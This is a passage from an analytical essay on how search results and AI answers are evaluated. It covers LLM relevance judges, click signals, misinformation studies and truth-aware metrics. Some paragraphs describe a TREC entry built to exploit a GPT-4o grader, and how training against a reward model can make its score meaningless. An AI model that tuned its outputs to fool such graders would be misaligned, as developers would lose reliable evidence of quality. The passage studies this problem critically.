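The user with a cold meets only part of this definition, because they have the need but lack the expertise, while a doctor has the expertise but no cold. Thomas and colleagues apply the word "gold" loosely. They call users' thumbs-up ratings of ChatGPT gold because they come from real users, then say that these ratings were not a valid measure of what OpenAI wanted. They also note that users can be satisfied with incorrect answers and dissatisfied with correct ones. A first-person judgment is therefore good evidence of what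 a person wanted and how they felt about the result, but it is good evidence of accuracy only if the person could tell whether the result was accurate.

### Language models as assessors

Since about 2022, language models have taken over much of the grading. The strongest evidence in their favour comes from Bing. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) tested how well different graders matched the choices of real searchers, using about 2.5 million pairs of results in which a searcher had marked one as better. OpenAI's GPT-4 was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers, compared with 24% for Microsoft employees and 19% for the best crowd workers. It cost a twentieth as much as the typical crowd workers.

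They got this result with a carefully chosen prompt. On an older TREC collection, the same team tried 42 rewordings of one good prompt. Agreement with the TREC assessors ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the wording did not predict which versions would do well. Two groups of trained people had scored 0.52 in an earlier study of similar material. Asking the model to rate topicality and trustworthiness before giving an overall grade helped a good deal, though the researchers suspect that working in steps mattered more than which qualities the model rated.

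*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Mackenzie, 2026) found that language models used to judge relevance consistently overrate passages that don't meet the searcher's need, often with high confidence, and that a passage's length and surface wording can affect their scores. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) found that such judges favour search engines that rank with language models, but its preliminary test found no bias against AI-written text.

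At TREC in 2024, Upadhyay and colleagues compared grades from NIST's assessors with those from UMBRELA, an open-source tool that gives OpenAI's GPT-4o a grading prompt modelled on Bing's. They used each set of grades to order 77 submitted rankings. The rank correlation (tau) between the two orderings was 0.89, about as high as between two sets of human assessors. They concluded that the tool could replace people for comparing systems. For individual queries, however, the correlation was only 0.55, and the tool graded more leniently. It gave the top grade to 384 passages that the human assessors graded one level lower, while both gave the top grade to only 263.

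Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disagreed, and had an unusual piece of evidence. *UMBRELA* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, had announced in advance that TREC would use it. A team from the University of Waterloo therefore submitted a ranking designed to exploit automatic grading. The team pooled results from 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o grade them and put the highest-graded passages first. This entry came 5th by UMBRELA's grades and 28th by the human ones. (Thomas and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, describe the entry as using UMBRELA's own output. According to Clarke and Dietz, it used the same underlying model with a different prompt, which makes the result more worrying, since the team didn't need a copy of the test.)

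Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team doing something similar with UMBRELA itself. Re-ranking by UMBRELA's grades improved the results even according to human assessors, so the tool ranks results well. But its scores stopped being informative. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 by its grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human ones. Among the top five systems, tau fell to −0.40, which means the tool and the human assessors ordered seven of the ten pairs differently.

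Soboroff objects more generally that grading a document and retrieving it are the same task, predicting whether it is relevant, and that no system can score higher than the answer key. If a model writes the key, a better model will lose points wherever it corrects the first model's mistakes. Soboroff acknowledges that human answer keys have the same problem, but their ceiling is at least human performance.

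Thomas and colleagues (2026) reply that disagreement between two graders doesn't show which one is wrong. Finding out requires comparing both with gold judgments, as the Bing study did. This is a fair point about TREC 2024, because the human assessors were also guessing at strangers' needs. The queries came from Bing's logs, and NIST's assessors picked the ones that interested them. They also graded only 27 queries in full, so some of the drop from 5th to 28th could be noise.

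But the circularity problem remains, whoever was right about those 27 queries. Once a system contains its own grader, a high score shows only that the system's results match that grader's judgments. The Bing study measured agreement on one set of results, which doesn't guarantee agreement on the results of a system that developers have tuned to raise the grader's scores.

There are some partial defences. Alaofi, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation*, suggest treating the grader as a "slow search", a more expensive system that can evaluate and train a faster one, as long as researchers keep checking it against people. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) reports that its method resisted circularity when the evaluation was tied to source documents and used a grader from a different model family. These measures give the grader information or tendencies that the system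 lacks. Soboroff accepts a version of this idea, that a model given human judgments on the test queries can usefully grade systems that weren't given them.

### Training on the score

Search companies also train on human grades. In the US government's antitrust case against Google, the information scientist Douglas Oard argued that this had distorted a comparison between Google and Bing. Google's expert had relied on IS, a score that Google computes from its raters' grades, and Google led by about 3.9 points. For scale, a Google executive testified that removing all of Wikipedia from the search engine would lower the score by about half a point.

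*Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023) attributed part of Google's lead over Bing to "teaching to the test". A table adapted from Google's side lists several ranking components that Google had tuned on rating data, including one whose settings it chose by trying to maximize IS. Bing didn't train on IS, so Oard argued that the true gap was smaller. Google has said publicly that raters' grades don't directly affect rankings. That is consistent with the tuning if a grade never moves the page it describes but helps set the rules for ranking all pages.

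Oard made this argument while testifying against Google, and a smaller gap helped the government's case. The public slides don't quantify the effect. Training on the ratings may also have improved Google's search, as re-ranking with UMBRELA improved the systems at TREC. Google's internal documents, as Oard quotes them, show that the company knew the score had limits. One calls the score "an approximation of user utility", and others warn that raters may not understand technical queries and tend to undervalue fresh results.

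A reward model is also an evaluation, and its whole purpose is this kind of training. Unlike a TREC assessor's list of grades, it has to estimate grades for answers unlike any that people have judged. Gienapp, Scells and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* that a generated answer is a new text, so researchers can't look up its grade in an existing pool or assume that every ungraded answer is bad.

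The UMBRELA simulation suggests that training against a reward model can improve an assistant while making the reward model's score worthless as evidence of how much it improved. Developers therefore need a second evaluation that they haven't trained on, preferably by someone who knows more than the raters whose judgments trained the reward model.

Deliberately damaging a correct answer, as in the fifth principle, is an easy way to find falsehoods that a reward model fails to penalize. A developer could take the correct answer about colds, insert a claim that antibiotics will shorten the illness, and check whether the reward model's score drops. If it doesn't, the developer has found a fault in the reward model before the assistant learns to exploit it. The test only covers errors the developer can already recognize, so it works better for colds than for questions on which experts still disagree.

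## What does a click say about a result?

Besides using paid assessors, search companies learn from which results their users click on and which they skip. In 2016, the Google engineer Eric Lehman wrote in slides for a staff meeting, "We do not understand documents. We fake it." The slides later became an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case. Lehman explained that, beyond some basic features, Google's systems hardly looked at documents. They recorded how people reacted, and if people reacted well to a document, Google assumed it was good. He called this account grossly simplified, but said that using people's reactions was the source of Google's "magic".

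Learning from users' reactions failed on documents that were new, recently changed or rarely shown, because Google had few reactions to go on. Lehman also concluded that Google had to design its pages so that they served users and let Google learn from what people did on them.

### Navboost

One of these systems, Navboost, counts how often users click on each document for each query, with separate counts for different places and types of device. Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak* summarizes trial testimony by Nayak, a senior Google engineer, along with other exhibits. Navboost dates from 2005 or earlier. It used the last 18 months of clicks until 2017, and has used the last 13 months since. Nayak called it important but only one of perhaps a hundred signals. It can't help rank a page until users have clicked on it, and they can't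 do that until another part of the search engine has retrieved it.

Clicks are attractive because there are so many of them. One internal presentation compared about a million ratings from Google's assessors with about 100 billion clicks. The clicks showed, for example, that Google was ranking pages with "dvm" (Doctor of Veterinary Medicine) in the title too low for queries that began with "dr". A set of 15,000 rated queries contained only a couple of relevant examples, while the click data contained about a million.

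The same presentation called clicks a "proxy objective". It described a strategy of predicting what people would click, boosting those results and then fixing the problems this caused. A search engine that optimized only for clicks would promote click-bait and pornography and rank official sites lower. But the presentation also said that showing people what they want to click was close to Google's real goal.

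Nayak sounded more sceptical later. According to *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), notes published by the U.S. Department of Justice, Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they are easy to manipulate and "a poor proxy for enhancing user experience". Google's lawyers were on the call, and the case had turned to what data Google should share with competitors, so the company had a reason to play down the value of clicks. The two accounts are still fairly compatible, because both treat clicks as a proxy that needs correcting, though they differ on how good a proxy clicks are.

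### Where people look and where they click

For *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked students' eyes as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. In the first phase, the 29 students with full eye-tracking data looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more.

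To test whether Google's first result was simply better, the researchers ran a second phase in which they intercepted Google's results before they reached the browser. Some students saw the normal order, others saw the top two results swapped, and a third group saw the whole list reversed. This phase produced usable eye-tracking data from only 16 students, none of whom suspected anything. Assessors separately ranked the result summaries by how promising they looked.

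A longer account, *Evaluating Accuracy of Implicit Feedback in Web Search* (Joachims and colleagues, 2007), gives the counts for searches in which a student clicked on just one of the top two results.

| Order shown | Result the assessors preferred | Clicks on the first only | Clicks on the second only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
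| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

Students almost always chose the better result when it came first, and usually missed it when it came second. In both conditions, chance alone would produce such a difference about three times in a thousand. The real uncertainty is greater, because the same few students supplied many of the clicks. The 2005 paper attributes the pattern to trust in Google. The 2007 version offers trust only as a conjecture. That seems right, because a habit of clicking on the first link would produce the same pattern.

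Reversing the whole list made students click further down, at an average position of 4.03 compared with 2.66, so they did notice that the top results were poor. But they also clicked on worse results, which averaged 2.45 on the assessors' ranking, where 1 is best, compared with 2.10 in the normal order. A click therefore depends partly on the quality of the other results on the page.

For these reasons, Joachims and colleagues read a click as a comparison between results and advise against reading it as a grade. Someone who clicks on the third result but not the second has probably seen both, so the third probably looked better. In the first phase, this rule matched the assessors' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.5% agreement between two assessors.

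Another rule, that a clicked result is better than an unclicked one just below it, was even more accurate in the first phase, at 84.1%. But Google tends to put better results higher up, so the rule would be 62.4% accurate even if people always clicked the first link without reading anything. When the researchers reversed the list, the rule's accuracy was only 70.0%.

These assessors judged summaries, which are also what people see when they decide what to click. In the second phase, assessors also judged the pages themselves. The first rule matched their preferences between summaries 83.1% of the time and between pages 78.2% of the time. The gap is small and could be chance, but some drop would be expected because a summary can make a page look better than it is.

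### Correcting for position

According to the notes of Nayak's call, an early Google signal compared how often people clicked on a link with how often Google showed it. For "currency conversion", a reasonable first link might be no better than the second, but it would get more clicks because it came first, and a ranking based on those clicks would keep it first. A Google engineer changed the calculation to account for position.

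The usual way to do this starts from a simple model, which Wang and Pregibon (2010), in *User browsing models*, state as a product:

P(click) = P(the user looks at the result) × P(the user clicks, having looked)

The last term is the result's attractiveness, also called its perceived relevance. It equals the click rate divided by the chance that the user looked at the result. If everyone looks at the first result and 30 people in 100 click on it, its attractiveness is 0.3. If only 20 in 100 look at the fifth result and 12 of them click on it, its attractiveness is 0.6.

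- First result: 0.30 / 1.00 = 0.30
- Fifth result: 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60

The first result got two and a half times as many clicks, but the fifth is twice as attractive to people who see it.

Search companies can't track everyone's eyes, so they have to estimate how often people look at each position. *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*, by Wang, Golbandi and colleagues, describes the existing method, which is to shuffle the results for a small share of searches. After shuffling, every position holds equally good results on average, so under the model any difference in clicks comes from how often people look. If the shuffled results got 40 clicks per 100 searches in first place and 8 in fifth, people would be looking at fifth place 20% as often as first. Shuffling gives the users in those searches worse results.

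The answer also depends on the estimate of how many people looked at the fifth result. If 40 in 100 actually did, its attractiveness would be 0.12 / 0.40, or 0.30, and the two results would tie.

The eye-tracking experiment points to a more serious weakness in the model, which assumes that position has no further effect once someone has looked at a result. Students looked at the first two results about equally often but still clicked the first more, even when assessors thought it was worse. Dividing clicks by the chance of looking doesn't remove that advantage, so the top result will still seem better than it is.

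Whether people look at a result also depends on the results above it. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the rankings of a major search engine and tested four explanations of position bias against the resulting clicks. A "cascade" model, in which people read down the list and stop at the first result that seems worthwhile, best explained the clicks on the top few positions. Under this model, people look at the fifth result less often when the results above it are good, so a single figure for how often they look at position five is at best an average.

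### What is left after the correction

*Beyond Position Bias* (Yue, Roehrig and Patel, 2010) looked for cases where an eye-catching summary made a result seem more relevant than it was, and found substantial evidence that clicks on a commercial search engine favour results with more attractive titles. Greg Linden's blog post *Google on presentation bias in search* (2010) explains that the researchers, several of them from Google, examined how bold type in titles and summaries changed click rates. Search engines usually bold the query's words, so a page could gain clicks just by repeating those words in its title.

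Suppose the query in the worked example was "antibiotics for a cold". The first result is a public health page explaining that antibiotics don't work on colds, and the fifth is titled "The antibiotic that clears a cold in two days". The accurate page leads by 30 clicks to 12 before the correction, but the false one leads by 60% to 30% after it. The correction has worked properly, because it measures how tempting each result is to people who see it. The accurate page was ahead only because of its position, and a search engine that ranked by the corrected figure would put the false page first.

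These numbers are invented, and how often searchers favour false pages is a separate empirical question. But neither factor in the model measures whether a page is true, so more data and better estimates of where people look can't show that either. Google treats reliability as a separate signal. The notes of Nayak's call mention reports that a Holocaust denier's page came top for the query "did the Holocaust occur", after which Google changed its systems to put reliable results first.

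### Letting two rankings compete

A company often only needs to know which of two ranking methods is better, but counting clicks for each separately is an unreliable way to find out. In a 2008 study of a search engine for academic articles, Filip Radlinski and colleagues compared rankings that differed greatly in quality. The time to the first click, the position of clicks and the share of searches without a click did not reliably track those differences. Interleaving, which merges the two rankings into one list, quickly identified the better one.

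*Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics* (Radlinski and Craswell, 2010) summarizes that study and explains a version of interleaving that works like picking teams for a game. Suppose method A ranks pages P, Q, R, and method B ranks Q, S, T.

1. A coin toss gives A the first pick, and A takes P.
2. B takes Q, its top page.
3. The teams are level, so there is another toss. B wins and takes S.
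4. A's next choice, Q, has gone, so A takes R.

The user sees P, Q, S, R as an ordinary list. If they click on Q and S, B wins this search by two clicks to none. If they click on one page from each team, the search is a tie, which the researchers ignore. Over many searches, the coin gives each method the better positions equally often, so people's tendency to click near the top of the list helps both about equally.

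Radlinski and Craswell tried this on five pairs of ranking methods from a large commercial search engine, with about 220,000 searches for each pair. They also scored the methods on roughly 12,000 queries graded by trained assessors. Interleaving and the assessors' scores tended to agree. For very small improvements, 50,000 interleaved searches with clicks were about as reliable as 5,000 graded queries, and the searches are much cheaper for a company that already has users. For the smallest improvement, even 10,000 graded queries were too few to tell with confidence which method was better using nDCG.

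Interleaving is also far more sensitive than an A/B test, because each user compares both methods directly. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* (Bi, Castells and colleagues, 2022) reported a sixtyfold gain in sensitivity across ten product search experiments.

The coin toss cancels the effect of a result's position on clicks, but not the effect of its title. If method B tends to rank pages that promise a quick cure highly, it will add those pages to the merged list and get credit for the clicks on them. Agreement with assessors is some reassurance, but the assessors may share the users' tastes or mistakes. The choices used to train a reward model have the same limit, because they also record only which option looked better.

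### Worse results, more searches

Some measures of user behaviour can improve when results get worse. In 2012 Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft described an experiment at Bing in which a bug gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% because people had to search again, and revenue per user rose by more than 30% because they clicked on more advertisements. Both were important business measures at Bing, and a company that relied on them would have kept the bug.

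Kohavi's team took the number of queries apart. For a fixed group of users,

queries per user = sessions per user × queries per session

where a session is a burst of searching that ends after a spell of inactivity. More sessions are probably a good sign, because people are choosing to come back. More queries within a session often mean that the search is going badly. Take a person who used to search in 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 20 queries in all. If poor results cut that to 9 sessions but raised the queries in each to 2.5, the total would go up to 22.5 even though the person was using Bing on fewer occasions. The team therefore recommended sessions per user as a main measure of success.

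Small changes in how often users return are hard to detect because people differ so much in how often they search. Kohavi's team found that running an experiment for longer barely narrowed the uncertainty. The measure also misses failures that users don't notice. Users can tell when a search fails to find what they wanted, and may switch to a competitor. But someone who reads that antibiotics cure colds, takes some and recovers when the cold would have ended anyway has good reason to come back, because the answer seems to have worked.

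### When nobody clicks

A person who leaves a search without clicking may be satisfied because a summary on the results page answered the question. Jane Li and colleagues at Google called this good abandonment in 2009. One of the students' questions in the eye-tracking experiment, where the tallest mountain in New York is, can be answered this way. A search without any click used to look like a failure, and reversing the results in that experiment cut clicks from 0.80 to 0.64 per query, which fits that reading.

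Improving a search engine can reduce its clicks, because some users find what they need on the results page and leave satisfied, which is called good abandonment. If a company puts the answer at the top of the page and then judges the change by clicks, the change may look like a failure. If the company treats leaving without a click as a good sign, it will count people who gave up as satisfied. To distinguish the two groups, it needs other evidence, such as whether people searched again or what they reported when asked.

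The equivalent of good abandonment is normal for an assistant, since a user who got what they needed has nothing left to do. The user with a cold might leave after answer A, pleased to have the name of an antibiotic, or after answer B, persuaded that they don't need one, and the log would look the same. If the two answers were search results, the company could at least see which one the user clicked.

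### Clicks beside an AI overview

Many search engines now combine the two designs, with an AI-written summary, or AI overview, above the usual links. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether people's behaviour on such pages reveals what they think of the overview. The team, from Renmin University of China and the search company Baidu, had 31 people make 554 queries in a laboratory and rate each overview from 1 to 5. They also collected 6,589 queries from about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine, who gave their ratings in a pop-up questionnaire.

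Several of the old signals have become ambiguous:

| Behaviour | Usual reading in web search | Other possible reading beside an AI overview |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on a link | The result looked relevant | The overview left something out |
| Spends over 30 seconds on the linked page | The page was useful | The page supplied what the overview lacked |
| Makes another, similar query | The first search failed | The user is following the overview's advice |
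| Clicks on nothing | The search failed | The overview was enough |

A long visit to a linked page could also mean that a good overview made the user curious to learn more. In one of the study's examples, a person searched for "Conference poster layout", kept the overview on screen for 42.6 seconds and then searched for "Two-column poster, color scheme". Under the old rule, the second query suggests that the first had failed. The study's system inferred that the person had adopted the recommended layout and moved on to colours, and that the long viewing time might mean the overview was wordy. The person had ticked "Too Verbose" but not "Not What I Wanted".

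Simple rules predicted users' ratings poorly on the commercial data. A rule based on clicks and repeated queries had a correlation of 0.18 with the ratings, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one, and a rule based on time spent had a correlation of 0.29. The study's own method uses a language model to interpret each action in light of the query, the overview and the linked pages, and then predict a rating. After training on users' ratings, its correlation was 0.46, the best in the study. That still accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings, and the typical prediction was off by about one point on the five-point scale.

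Behaviour did add information. With an untrained language model, the correlation was 0.41 when the model received the record of what the user did and 0.35 when it did not. The difference was larger in the laboratory data, 0.41 against 0.29.

Wang, Shi and colleagues also compared users' ratings with automatic scores for faithfulness, meaning whether the sources support the overview. On the commercial data, the correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.08. They could be this low even if users care about accuracy, because the automatic scores are imperfect and an overview can be faithful to a source that is wrong. The correlations could also be low if most overviews were faithful, since the scores would then vary little. A separate correctness score, assigned by a language model, had a correlation with ratings of 0.29 on the commercial data but only 0.07 in the laboratory.

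As a next step, the team suggests using predicted satisfaction as a reward for training the systems that write overviews. It would be a better reward than raw clicks because it is an attempt to infer why people clicked. But on these figures, an overview that claimed more than its sources support would lose little reward unless it also disappointed the user in a way they could see.

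## Do searchers choose false answers, and can a score count against them?

In the worked example of click correction, a page that promised a quick cure beat an accurate one, but those clicks were imaginary. In studies of real medical searches, people favour pages that answer "yes" or "it works", whether or not that is true.

In *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* (2013), Ryen White of Microsoft Research studied yes-or-no health questions for which physicians had supplied consensus answers, using a survey, human labels for search results and a search engine's logs. Searchers preferred "yes" more often than the physicians' answers justified, and the search engine's results also leaned towards "yes" regardless of the truth. About half of the answers that searchers settled on were wrong, roughly the same as if they had guessed at random.

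People who lean towards "yes" don't necessarily like falsehoods. This bias does no harm when a treatment works, but it misleads people when the treatment doesn't, as with antibiotics for colds.

In a follow-up, *Belief Dynamics in Web Search*, White found that searching only slightly changed what people already believed. Those beliefs also affect which results people select, and White warned that a search engine that learns its rankings from many people's selections can become skewed. In *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search*, White and Eric Horvitz compared people's beliefs about treatments with Cochrane reviews, which pool the clinical evidence. They found signs of confirmation bias and of anchoring, a tendency to adjust too little from one's starting point.

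### What misleading results do to decisions

Logs record which pages people open but not what they conclude, so *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* (Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues, 2017) used a laboratory experiment. For each of ten treatments, such as cinnamon for diabetes and melatonin for jet lag, 60 university students chose between "helps", "does not help" and "inconclusive". According to Cochrane reviews, five of the treatments worked and five didn't.

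For two of the treatments, a student got no search results. For the other eight, the student got a page of ten results, with either eight correct and two incorrect or the reverse. The researchers also varied whether the highest-ranked correct result was first or third.

| What the students saw | Correct decisions | Opposite of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly wrong results, first correct page in third place | 23% | 41% |
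| Mostly wrong results, correct page in first place | 23% | 35% |
| No results | 43% | 20% |
| Mostly right results, two wrong pages on top | 59% | 13% |
| Mostly right results, correct page in first place | 70% | 6% |

The students made fewer correct decisions with mostly incorrect results than with no results. The order of the pages seems to have mattered less than the mix of correct and incorrect ones, and the difference between 59% and 70% could be due to chance. Putting a correct page first did not raise the share of correct decisions when most of the other pages contradicted it.

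The last column is the better measure of harm. The researchers had picked only treatments with a settled answer, so "inconclusive" always counted as incorrect, and the drop from 43% to 23% includes students who merely became unsure. But the share who chose the opposite of the truth also roughly doubled.

Familiarity with a treatment gave some protection. When most of the search results were wrong, students who said they were familiar with the treatment decided correctly 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the other students. Even 34% is no better than the 43% for students in general who saw no results.

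Students who had search results also leaned towards "yes", recognizing 55% of the treatments that worked but only 33% of those that didn't. Part of this gap may come from the materials, because for some treatments the researchers struggled to find eight pages that called the treatment ineffective and used pages about side effects instead.

These students were only pretending to have a medical question, and they couldn't run a second search. Someone with a real illness might take more care, or be more eager to believe in a cure. The mix of results was fairly realistic, though. White and Ahmed Hassan had found that about 81% of a major search engine's top ten results for a treatment reported that it helped, and 7% reported that it didn't. Far fewer than 81% of the pages were wrong, because some of those treatments do work. But for a treatment that doesn't work, a results page with eight misleading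 entries out of ten would be ordinary.

Differences in method may explain why Pogacar and colleagues found these large shifts when White found that beliefs barely move. Pogacar and colleagues deliberately didn't ask students for their beliefs beforehand, because students who changed their minds would then have had to admit an error. They also used more lopsided results than most of the earlier studies. When White put every page with the correct answer above every page with the wrong one, people answered correctly 74.9% of the time if the truth was "yes" and 63.1% if it was "no".

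Even the misleading lists in the experiment contained two correct pages, one of them in the top three. A user who gets answer A from an assistant sees no correct page, so a wrong answer could well have a larger effect on them.

### A Holocaust-denial page in first place

In December 2016, the journalist Carole Cadwalladr found that Google's first result for "did the Holocaust happen" was a page on the neo-Nazi site Stormfront titled "Top 10 reasons why the Holocaust didn't happen". Fortune (2016) reported the result and Google's initial decision to leave it in place.

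The page was exactly on topic, and its title nearly repeated the query. An article in The Conversation suggested that the US Holocaust Memorial Museum could improve the ranking of its own page about denial by adding the question "Did the Holocaust happen?" to the text. That edit would have given readers no new facts, but it would have made the page more relevant to Google's algorithm.

The result also had little competition. In *Official*, a Search Engine Land article about Google's response, Danny Sullivan put the query at about 300 of the roughly 5.5 billion searches Google handled each day. Hardly anyone who would have objected to the result had seen it, let alone written a competing page.

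Sullivan also discussed a theory that clicks had kept the page on top. If most people who typed the question already doubted the Holocaust, they might have clicked on the denial page more than the others. Google maintained that clicks did not directly affect its rankings in this way. The theory looks more plausible now that the antitrust trial has revealed how Navboost uses clicks. At 300 searches a day, the 18 months of data that Navboost then used would have covered about 160,000 searches for this question. But nobody has shown that clicks put the page on top, and the wording and the lack of competition might have been enough to put it there.

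Cadwalladr spent more than £500 on ads to put accurate pages above the result, according to the Campaign Against Antisemitism. In an article archived by News Sniffer, she accused Google of serving neo-Nazi propaganda to anyone who asked whether the Holocaust was real.

On December 20, Google announced a change to its algorithm, and the museum's page began to appear first, with Stormfront second. A few days later, Search Engine Land's *Google's top results for 'Did the Holocaust happen' now expunged* reported that the first page of results was free of denial sites, but Mic's *Did the Holocaust happen?* found them back on top on January 10. By March the results were better again. Sullivan credited this partly to Google's change and partly to the new pages people had published in response to the scandal, so it is hard to tell how much the algorithm had improved.

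Sullivan thought Google needed a policy it could defend across many queries, and warned that penalizing sites for claims they couldn't prove might mean banning religious ones. He also rejected a charge in the Guardian that Google favoured the far right, after finding searches that returned insulting pages about white people. Bing did better than Google on the original question, but its first result for "was the holocaust a hoax" was a page claiming it was. Sullivan added in Search Engine Land's *A deep look at Google's biggest-ever search quality crisis* that no independent body regularly measured search quality. The public therefore couldn't know whether Google was getting worse or people had started to notice old failures.

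Google said in April 2017 that about 0.25% of daily queries had been returning offensive or clearly misleading content, and that it had adjusted its ranking signals to favour more authoritative pages. If that means 0.25% of searches, it comes to nearly 14 million a day.

Google described such content as "not what people are looking for", but its instructions to raters also covered cases in which people were looking for it. Better relevance would not solve the problem in those cases. Associated Press' *Google hopes to improve search quality with 'offensive' flag* (2017) quotes a new rule that raters should flag upsetting or offensive pages "even if the result satisfies the user intent". Search Engine Land's *Google launches new effort to flag upsetting or offensive content in search* reports that Google had already used ratings from a trial of the new rules in its December change.

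Under the rules, raters had to assume that people who ask about such topics want to learn, rather than to have their prejudices confirmed. Google thus overrode what some searchers might have wanted when they asked a question, but someone who searched for a white supremacist site by name was still supposed to get it.

### Rating the page and the fit separately

Under Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), the version of these instructions current in September 2025, raters judge most results on two scales. For Page Quality, they ignore the query and consider how well the page achieves its purpose and how much people can trust it. For Needs Met, they consider how well the result serves someone who typed the query.

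A page gets Google's lowest Page Quality rating if it misleads people in a way that could harm them, even if its source seems expert. This includes claims that plain facts refute, such as a false election date, claims that contradict well-established expert consensus, such as that lemons cure cancer, and harmful theories with no reasonable evidence, such as that world leaders are lizard people.

Errors can also lower the Needs Met rating. For the query "who is hitler's daughter", Google gives the example of a blog post claiming she is Angela Merkel, the former German chancellor. The post is on topic, but it gets the worst rating, Fails to Meet, because it is wrong. Another example is a result that says a man invented stairs in 1948. Sullivan had pointed out in 2017 that Google was giving 1948 as its answer to when stairs were invented.

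If the three answers about colds were web pages, A, which recommends an antibiotic, would probably get the lowest Page Quality rating and fail on Needs Met. C, the passage on the structure of viruses, could have high Page Quality but would also fail on Needs Met. Only B could do well on both scales.

This depends on raters noticing the error. Google asks them to research important claims, but only as far as the time for the task allows. The same applies to AI-written summaries. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) reports that Google added rating examples for these summaries in 2025.

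### Subtracting harm from help

Researchers who use test collections have tried to design a single score that accounts for truth. In a standard score such as nDCG, the worst grade is zero, so a page that leads someone to choose a useless treatment hurts a search engine's score no more than an irrelevant page does. Pogacar and colleagues proposed giving misleading pages a "negative gain".

Two of them, Mark Smucker and Charles Clarke, later helped organize the Health Misinformation track at TREC, which ran from 2020 to 2022 and tested search engines on health questions with known answers. In 2021, assessors recorded how useful each page was, how credible it seemed, and whether it supported or opposed the treatment. They didn't need to know the correct answer, because the organizers had determined it from the medical evidence. Useful pages that agreed with the known answer counted as helpful,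 and those that contradicted it counted as harmful. If the evidence changes, the organizers can recalculate the scores without having anyone reread the pages.

The track's measure is called compatibility. The organizers draw up an ideal list of the helpful pages, best first, and a second list of the harmful pages, worst first. Helpful compatibility is how closely a search engine's ranking resembles the first list, and harmful compatibility is how closely it resembles the second. Each score is an average of the share of pages that the ranking and the list have in common in their top one, top two, top three, and so on, with more weight on the top of the list. Subtracting the harmful score from the helpful one gives an overall result.

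Suppose a collection contains three pages on antibiotics for a cold:

- "Quack" promises that an antibiotic will clear the cold. Its relevance grade is 3.
- "Clear" is a short public health page that explains why antibiotics won't help. Its grade is also 3.
- "Long" reaches the same conclusion after many paragraphs. Its grade is 2.

One search engine ranks the three results Quack, Clear, Long, and another ranks them Clear, Long, Quack. By relevance alone, the engine with Quack on top scores higher. Its relevance grades, in order, are 3, 3, 2, the best possible order, so its nDCG is 1. The other engine's grades are 3, 2, 3, for an nDCG of 0.98.

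For compatibility, the ideal helpful list is Clear followed by Long, and the harmful list contains only Quack. These lists are short enough to use a plain average, scaled so that the closest possible match scores 1.

1. Quack, Clear, Long shares 0, 1/2 and 2/3 of its pages with the helpful list at the three depths, a total of 1.17. The best possible total is 1 + 1 + 2/3, or 2.67, so its helpful score is 1.17/2.67 = 0.44.
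2. It shares 1, 1/2 and 1/3 with the harmful list. No ranking could share more, so its harmful score is 1.
3. Clear, Long, Quack matches the helpful list as closely as possible and scores 1.
4. It shares 0, 0 and 1/3 with the harmful list, so its harmful score is 0.33/1.83 = 0.18.

| Ranking | nDCG | Helpful | Harmful | Helpful minus harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quack, Clear, Long | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 | −0.56 |
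| Clear, Long, Quack | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Clear, Long, a page about cold weather | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the engine replaces Quack with an off-topic page. This is a serious loss in relevance, but it improves the combined score.

### Averaging relevance and credibility

In 2017, Christina Lioma, Jakob Grue Simonsen and Birger Larsen proposed several scores that combine relevance with credibility. The simplest scores the whole ranking twice, once with relevance grades and once with credibility grades, and takes a weighted average:

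combined score = λ × relevance score + (1 − λ) × credibility score

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the evaluator chooses. At 0.5, both qualities count equally. They also proposed a harmonic mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when one score is much worse than the other.

This approach needs no list of correct answers, so evaluators can apply it to unsettled questions. But a ranking can do well on both scores without containing any page that is both relevant and credible. For example, a list might rank Quack first and a reputable page about cold weather second. If these are the only two pages and each grade is 1 or 0, the list scores 1 for relevance and 0.63 for credibility, an average of 0.82. The harmonic mean is only slightly stricter, at 0.77. Multiplying each page's two grades before adding up the results would avoid the problem, because both pages would get zero.

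Credibility is also only a proxy for accuracy. If Quack had a professional design and a doctor's name on it, an assessor might well find it credible. That would raise its score, even though looking credible makes a false page more dangerous.

### What the combined scores cost

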